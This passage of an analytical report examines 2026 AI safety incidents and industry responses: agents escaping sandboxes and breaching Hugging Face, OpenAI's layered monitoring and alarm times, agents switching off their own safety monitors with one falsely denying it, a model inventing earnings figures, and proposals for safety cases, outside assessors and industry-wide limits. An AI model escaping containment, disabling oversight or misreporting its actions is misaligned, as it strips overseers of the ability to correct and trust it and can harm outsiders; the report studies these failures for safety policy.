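| Hugging Face breach | Training and testing | An OpenAI team in May, Hugging Face in July, then OpenAI's security alert | Delayed training and diverted engineers | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, more alignment training | Yes, another model reached the internet in September |
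| Claude incidents | Tests by outside partners | Anthropic after OpenAI's disclosure, and AISI | Paused tests and some training | Blocking software, stricter rules for testers, better training tasks | Less often in a simulation, but not eliminated |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | OpenAI | A planned release | More time to meet safety criteria | Unknown |

### Faster alarms

OpenAI's clearest improvement since July is that it notices escapes sooner. According to Business Today, probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can read the whole record before deciding whether to alert a person.

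OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the July breach. It reported that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a weak test by itself, because OpenAI had improved its monitors with the same incident in mind.

A real escape on 20 September provided better evidence. A model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet. OpenAI says that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, while the training was still running. In July, that had taken staff 11 days after the agents regained internet access. But the new isolation had still failed, less than a month after OpenAI described its plans to strengthen it.

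OpenAI responded by halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a control that it says can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An alarm after 30 minutes would be early enough to stop agents that need 30 hours to do serious damage, but agents working 60 times as fast would already have done it by then.

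Two cases in October exposed a different weakness. On 3 October, an agent misread an instruction about Slack and switched off security alerts. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it hadn't. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

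OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, and it doesn't know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tend to evade monitoring. Either possibility is troubling for a company that relies on agents to write its software. An agent can disable a monitor by carelessly copying code, without any hidden plan. The false denial in the second case is harder to attribute to eagerness, though the agent may have misreported what it did without intending to deceive the programmer.

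Brockman said that one of the layers, reading a model's reasoning, may become less useful as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with this.

### New rules for training and release

By autumn, OpenAI had moved some of its safety requirements from release to training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning before continuing it. Ideally, the documents would become safety cases, structured arguments backed by evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and admitted that such rigour is hard to reach with AI because each new level of ability brings unpredicted behaviour.

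OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what the company says it now does at each stage. OpenAI keeps the training environments for its most advanced models off the live internet and asks for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. It accepts that this will slow its releases. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI has to give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code, so it relies more on alignment and live monitoring.

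The 2023 case for iterative deployment was that developers learn from releasing models. OpenAI still learns from use, but it now treats training itself as a time when a model can do harm. A developer that must show a model is safe before finishing its training can't wait for customers to find the faults.

OpenAI also began to publish reports on misalignment even when it had no complete fix. It released six in September, covering faults it had discovered between April and August. In one, a model that failed to find earnings figures for a California county invented some and presented them as real. In another, a model inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries of its work. Earlier publication helps other developers look for the same faults, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

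In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and some of its internal records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

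Critics thought the assessors' access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that the assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement. The missing access matters because a central failure in the July case was that one group of staff didn't know what another had seen, and an assessor can't tell from records of a model's behaviour whether the people who read them told anyone.

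### Faults in testing and faults in use

None of the four cases began with a customer's complaint. Only OpenAI's long-running model clearly involved deployment, because staff were using it for real work, but the GitHub entry in that case came from an internal evaluation. The Hugging Face breach arose from training and testing. Anthropic's incidents happened in tests, and internal tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Of OpenAI's six misalignment reports, at least three concern behaviour during training. The October cases involved internal deployment, since the agents were doing coding jobs for the company.

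The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that developers respond to serious failures, and that some failures appear before a model can take over AI research. But they are weak evidence that ordinary use will reveal such failures, because most came from tests that pushed agents to hack or from training that rewarded success by any means. Few customers would leave an agent to attempt 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. Anthropic warns that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce these failures, because testers run them thousands of times and the tests favour persistence.

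A hopeful reading is that if testing reveals dangerous behaviour before release, developers have more time to fix it than the six-step argument assumes. But this only helps if the test is better contained than the product would be. In July, a private test harmed outsiders, and OpenAI had deliberately run it with weaker safeguards than its public products have.

### Where the pressure came from

Customers are the least visible source of pressure in these cases. OpenAI says that the July breach didn't affect customers' data or its products, so most customers had no service problems to complain about. Sales after July would be a poor measure of how customers felt, because OpenAI released stronger models in the same months, and a customer may disapprove of a company's safety record while still paying for its latest model.

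Developers had a more direct reason to act when the damage was to their own systems. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI would have had to fix the weakness that allowed this even if it cared nothing about outsiders. Anthropic had a similar motive for its security campaign in April, because it had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

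Reputation mattered too. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because the timing would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety," and that the company felt no pressure about it. Investors who would bear the cost of another breach may well have wanted to see the repairs first, though Altman's statement doesn't establish that.

Governments became more important as the year went on. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company put growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit can't have caused most of OpenAI's pauses, because they came before it, though the company may have expected a suit like it. The outside assessments are more clearly linked to government, because OpenAI said they supported its commitments under an agreement with the White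 House.

Altman gave another motive for the August slowdown. Mowshowitz quotes him telling the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has called for "extreme caution" about recursive self-improvement. In November he argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers have reliable ways to control them. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic might never release some of their new models. Axios's sources were more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions. Neither company had announced a general halt.

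Statements like these can serve a company's interests, since a company that warns its model is dangerous also advertises that the model is powerful. But the pauses delayed OpenAI and Anthropic in a close race, and they came soon after evidence that the models were hard to control. Fear of the next model and damage to a company's own systems explain the timing better than customers' displeasure does. The developers therefore had an incentive, but mostly not the one in the six-step argument.

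### Asking for limits on everyone

Anthropic distinguishes between two ways to slow down. A company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, or the whole industry can agree on a process that keeps rivals from racing. In 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter asking for more industry-wide coordination. The company said the world would benefit from having a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development as soon as possible.

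In September, Amodei made the same case in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other two steps need rivals or governments to take part. Altman supported the call but criticised companies that promise to slow down or act responsibly only if others do.

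People who thought their companies' own incentives were sufficient would have little reason to ask for such coordination. The requests suggest that the people making them expect competition to push them faster than they consider safe. Leading companies may also want rules that hinder their challengers. A company can have both motives, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart. But OpenAI made its request after pauses that it says hurt its competitive position, which makes the request more credible than one from a company that had never slowed down.

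The agreement that followed was weak. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it was voluntary and had no legal force. In the earlier example, two developers each gain 30 million dollars by refusing to pause. A promise without a penalty would not change their choice, but a fine of more than 30 million dollars would make pausing better for both. Companies may still keep to the accord to protect their reputations, since breaking a public promise to the president would attract attention.

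Both companies went further on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. This is the first of these measures aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, and it gives staff time to look for faults before the model can help build its successor. But two weeks is less than a sixth of the three-month repair cycle in the earlier illustration, so the wait is more useful for finding a serious fault than for repairing it.

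On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model passed each threshold, and society could raise the limits as methods of control improved. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. They also argued that common standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind those that take fewer. They said that OpenAI had paused its training without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

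InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, together with other tests. Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
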